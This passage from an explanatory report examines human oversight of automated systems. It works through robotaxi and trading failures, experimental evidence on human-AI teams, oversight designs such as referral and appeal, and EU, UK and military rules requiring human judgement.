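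Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, while competitors such as Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber had not done enough to prevent complacency. Uber later said that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

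Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's theory predicts this outcome fairly well. But the operator's only job during the trip was to watch, and she looked at her phone throughout, so she deserved part of the blame.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, then stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

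It is less clear whether a person could have avoided the first impact, although a cautious driver might have slowed down on seeing a pedestrian still in the next lane. Engineers whom Cruise hired to study the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over is normally a good rule, because a car that stops in the road can cause another crash. It was disastrous here because the software was wrong about what had just happened and nobody was in the car to look underneath.

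Cruise's staff then failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Investigators can demand a company's recordings, but they first have to know there is something to look for.

### When every car asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some blocked streets while they waited. The company suspended its service until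 the next day.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each answer a request in 30 seconds, so they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits. If 60 a minute arrive during a power cut, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 15 minutes. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block others, which may then ask for help too.

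Human drivers also struggled at junctions where the traffic lights were out, but each could use her own judgement immediately. Waymo had a small pool of people to help a large fleet, which works only if the cars need help at different times. In a power cut, they all need it at once. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. This change removes a human check that had itself caused the problem. It is probably right for an empty junction where the lights are out, but Waymo also has to avoid confident mistakes like those its cars made with school buses.

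### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car during drop-off time near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, that impact would have had more than five times the energy.

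NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The physics suggests that this is the right question. For a given braking force and distance, the starting speed squared minus the final speed squared is constant. The car's figures give

17² − 6² = 253

A car travelling about 1 mph more slowly, at √253 or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just before reaching the child if it had begun braking at the same point with the same force.

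Waymo's comparison presumably also starts the human driver at 17 mph. Braking slows that driver to 14 mph, which reduces the square of her speed by 17² − 14² = 93. If she had already slowed to 10 mph because of the double-parked cars, the same braking would have brought her down to √(10² − 93), or about 2.6 mph, and probably to a complete stop, because she would also have covered less ground before reacting. Many drivers do not slow down like this outside schools, and the machine clearly reacted faster than a person could. But a careful driver's advantage would have come from slowing down before the child appeared, and a comparison of reactions leaves that out.

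### Sorting the cases

Most of these failures contain a moment when an attentive person would probably have helped and another when nobody could have acted in time.

| | An attentive person would probably have helped | Nobody could have acted in time | People caused the failure or made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | In the first minutes of the sale, by slowing it | In the 15 seconds before the halt | The fund company chose a program that ignored price |
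| Knight Capital | Before the market opened, by reading the e-mails | Once trading began, for individual orders | A technician missed a server, and colleagues spread the fault |
| Citigroup | At the final screen, and when alerts appeared | For individual sales by the program | The trader mistyped the order and overrode the warnings |
| Uber | In the five seconds before impact | After the operator looked up | Uber removed safeguards, and the operator looked at her phone |
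| Cruise | After the car had first stopped | Possibly at the first impact | Another driver hit the woman first |
| Waymo, power cut | Only with many more assistants | When hundreds of requests arrived together | Waiting for human answers blocked the streets |
| Waymo, child | Before the child appeared, by driving more slowly | After the child ran out | No clear human cause has emerged |

The column for helpful people should be read with caution because it applies only if the person is paying attention. Knight, Citigroup and Uber each already had someone in a position to notice. Having more people watching might not have helped Citigroup much, because the colleagues who missed 284 alerts were busy answering clients' questions about the crash.

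The case for having a person present is strongest in the Cruise crash. The software's model of the crash did not include the fact that created the danger, there was time to stop and look, and almost anyone would have known what to do. The case is weakest in high-speed trading, where a person can set limits in advance or shut the system down but cannot judge each order. Citigroup's New York desk already had such a limit, and the London desk only needed to adopt the same one.

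## Whether human oversight works, and the laws that require it

Experiments that test people alone, the machine alone and the two together can show how often a supervisor improves a decision, which accident reports cannot. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. Several laws still require a person to supervise the machine, partly for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

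### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small online jobs. The paper put the results on one scale, Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

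| People working with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. A *g* of −0.23 means the average human-AI pair beats only about 41% of the scores that the better of the two gets alone.

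The first row suggests giving a model to bank officers who must make the final decision. If a bank's model already outperforms its officers, the last row suggests that giving them the final say would make the bank's decisions worse.

In one of the pooled studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's answers. The AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the same study's bird identification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% of the time with its help.

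Both groups had room to improve on the AI. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, at least one of them has the right answer for

1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 88%

of the hotel reviews, and for about 95% of the birds. People came close to that ceiling with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better by copying the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This is awkward for supervision, because organisations have most reason to automate the tasks at which machines are better.

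Comparing human-AI pairs with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the pairs. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck and overstates the winner's ability. This bias may explain some of the pairs' losses, but it cannot explain their gains where people were better than AI, because it makes those gains look smaller.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the parts they were better at. The average gain in those experiments was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the approach is promising but has almost no evidence to support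 it.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of it. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier, and better ones would presumably move more tasks into the last row of the table. Most of the experiments measured something like average accuracy, which weights all errors equally.

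### Admissions officers and two scores

In most of these experiments, the researchers set up the tasks themselves. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) instead studied experienced admissions officers doing their real job at a selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. The researchers built two models that predicted admission decisions about equally well. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

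Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck. The data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The detailed results are also erratic. The paper reports that when the scores were three points apart, officers admitted 4.0% of applicants whose higher score they saw and 1.6% of those whose lower score they saw. When the scores were five points apart, the figures were 0.4% and 4.7%. No sensible use of the score would produce both patterns, so chance probably played a part.

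Still, the officers clearly did not pass on the models' disagreements as an automatic cut-off would have done, though this does not show that they were catching errors. Officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the officers ignored it or weighed it sensibly. The study also had no right answers to check the officers' decisions against, since the models predicted the university's own past decisions.

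The result probably applies best to a loan officer who has a full file, time to read it and no pressure to follow the score. The university presented its scores as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and its admissions officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide and only the machine's data has none of these advantages.

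Other field studies that Lee and colleagues cite show that human discretion can correct an algorithm's unfairness or add to it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screening calls about child welfare took up cases involving black children more often than those involving white children. The gap was 9%, but would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. A second study found that such staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But judges in Kentucky who departed from recommended bail terms imposed harsher ones on black defendants more often than on comparable white defendants.

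### Five ways to use a person

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. A person can take over when the machine fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An organisation needs to decide which aim it wants, because a driver who takes over from a broken system doesn't have to drive better than a working one.

The table compares five arrangements by what the person needs.

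| | Time | Information | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Enough for each case, however fast the machine proposes them | Evidence from a source other than the machine's | To refuse, without a penalty for delay | An officer approves each target of an air strike |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Enough for the referred cases, including a sudden rush | The case and the reason for the machine's doubt | To decide the case | A robotaxi asks a remote assistant whether a school bus has its signals on |
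| Right of appeal | Days or weeks after the decision | The main reasons for the decision and the applicant's own account | To reverse the decision | A baker whose loan the bank refused shows that the roadworks have ended |
| Automatic limits | Only beforehand, to choose the limit | What normal use looks like and how much harm is tolerable | To set a limit that operators cannot lift alone | A drone can attack only in one area and for 15 minutes |
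| Safe stop | Seconds, or none if the machine stops itself | A sign that something is wrong, but not its cause | To stop the machine without asking permission | A driverless car stays where it is after a collision until someone has checked |

Oversight is most demanding when people must approve every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three experts to supervise an AI that graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots or concentrating on borderline answers.

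A workshop with twelve people is weak evidence, but the participants' frustration matters. Faas and colleagues say a supervisor needs control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly, as well as knowledge and the power to intervene. A tedious job can undermine her alertness and motivation, however much authority she has.

Under referral, the machine decides clear cases and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a lending model gets 18 of 900 clear cases and 30 of 100 borderline cases wrong. Suppose also that a loan officer corrects 60% of the model's errors in the cases she reviews, but overturns 10% of its correct decisions.

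| | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| The officer reviews nothing | 48 |
| She reviews all 1,000 cases | 114 |
| She reviews only the 100 borderline cases | 37 |

Her skill is the same in both reviews, but a borderline case is much more likely to contain an error for her to correct. She would also have ten times as long for each case, which might make her more accurate. However, referral cannot catch errors the machine makes with high confidence, because those cases are never sent to her. It also fails when too many cases become doubtful at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

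A right of appeal lets the people affected choose which decisions a human reviews. Suppose a bank refuses 300 applicants, 30 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly refused appeal and 10% of the others do, the officer receives 39 appeals, of which 12 deserve to succeed. Almost a third of the cases she reviews contain a mistake, compared with a tenth of all refusals, and the applicants may bring soft information that the model never had. But 18 wrongly refused applicants never appeal. Appeals also don't catch loans that the bank should not have approved, and in war they come too late.

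Automatic limits don't depend on anyone paying attention at the critical moment. If software limited the Harpy drone's search to 15 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours, the drone would have less than a tenth of the time to find a wrong target. It would also miss some real targets, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the lower risk of a wrong target justifies missing them.

Being able to stop an automated system is a useful safeguard only when stopping is safe. A bank can suspend its lending model for an afternoon with little harm, and a car can usually pull over or stay where it is, but an air-defence battery that stops during a missile attack leaves the people it defends unprotected.

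### A borrower's rights in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on a contract or consent does not need someone to approve every loan, but it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

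The word "solely" left a gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny responsibility by saying that it had decided nothing, even though the bank could say that it did not know how the score worked.

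Under this ruling, having a loan officer make the final decision is not enough if she nearly always follows the score. But the court did not say how strong the score's influence has to be. Lee and colleagues' method could help measure that influence. A lender could calculate two equally accurate scores for each applicant, show its officers one at random, and see how often their decisions follow it.

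Article 22 may also encourage lenders to give an officer real influence over every decision, simply to escape the rule, even when their model is better than their officers. The pooled experiments suggest that this would make the decisions worse. Automating the decision and offering a good appeal could serve borrowers better. Britain has moved in that direction with a 2025 act that allows most automated decisions if the firm informs the person and offers human review.

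The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a baker can use Article 22 if she borrows in her own name but not if she borrows through a limited company.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the duties. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-safety law and does not cover military systems.

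These duties were due to apply to lending from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output, a point similar to the one in the SCHUFA ruling.

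Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, objects that a regulator can see whether a bank has appointed and trained a supervisor, but not whether the supervisor would catch an error. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That figure does not show whether they made more errors with the AI than without it.

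His objection is sound about paperwork, but a bank can measure its supervisors' performance by planting errors. Airports test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If a bank hides 50 known mistakes among an officer's ordinary files and she finds 30, she catches about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The bank can also include decisions it knows to be right and measure how often she overturns them. It can then use the two rates to work out whether she reduces the number of errors.

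### "Appropriate" judgement in war

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The January 2023 version required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". In 2018, American diplomats had told other governments that the right level could differ between weapons and situations, and that the phrase did not mean manual control of each shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where to put an air-defence battery and when to switch it to automatic mode.

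That flexibility makes sense for a weapon that has seconds to stop a missile, but it also makes the phrase hard to enforce, because almost any arrangement can count as appropriate. The 2023 version relied more on procedure, requiring senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Its exemptions included supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. This would probably cover the Patriot, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive is also the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

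A treaty could bind rival powers as well. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that their conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

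The new mandate for the UN's group of government experts is a small step forward. Under the previous one, recorded in a document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can now develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding. Campaigners had wanted much more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and in October 163 states in a UN committee had backed negotiations.

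The experts had already agreed on some content in September. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair told a preparatory meeting that this included requirements for control and human judgement, and for users to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted. Russia said that human control matters but that each state should choose its form, an approach that could let an army count a 20-second glance at a target as control.

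The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting all others. These rules would limit what a weapon may do, so they would depend less on how carefully an officer watches it. Governments would still have to agree on how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned.

Even a binding treaty might not cover cases like the strike on the school in Minab. A December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In Minab, software recommended the target, but people approved it. The existing laws of war apply with or without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate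 harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

### Cars without drivers

Road laws increasingly allow vehicles to drive themselves with nobody watching. California lets companies with a permit run cars with no one inside, as long as staff can communicate with the car remotely. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law combines referral with a safe stop, because a technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off from a distance.

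Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, Waymo's usual comparison. The act also makes a company responsible for how the car drives itself, so that passengers are not blamed for software they could not control.

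Legislators can do this for cars partly because a regulator can count crashes per million miles and withdraw a permit, as California did when it suspended Cruise. Armies have few comparable records, and their opponents try to deceive the machine. This explanation fits lending less well, because banks have plenty of data on repayments and could also meet a performance standard. Legislators probably treat lending differently because of what people want after a bad decision. Someone injured by a robotaxi mainly needs treatment and compensation, whereas a refused borrower wants a reason and a chance to change the outcome.

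### Green's objection

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency can buy a biased risk score, assure the public that an official makes the final decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

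The pooled experiments support the first part of Green's argument where the machine is better than the person. The child-welfare studies count against applying it everywhere, because those staff had information of their own and corrected some of the algorithm's faults. The second part is harder to test. Green analysed policies and earlier research, which cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a flawed system if they could not have promised oversight. Some might have bought it anyway and run it without supervision.

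Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Faas and colleagues give the usual ethical reason, that oversight ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to speak to a person who can listen and reverse the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model on average.

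This reply is convincing for appeals but much less convincing for routine approval. An officer who signs 300 refusals a day gives none of those applicants a hearing. Blaming her for the wrong refusals would make her what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". The bank can answer for the system it chose, and the manager who set the officer's workload can answer for it, whether or not anyone signs each refusal.

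Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that research supports the planned form of oversight. The agency would then submit its case to public review. A bank could gather much of that evidence within weeks by planting errors. An army could plant errors in exercises, for instance by adding a school falsely labelled as a military site to a practice target list, although officers usually have more time in an exercise than in a war.
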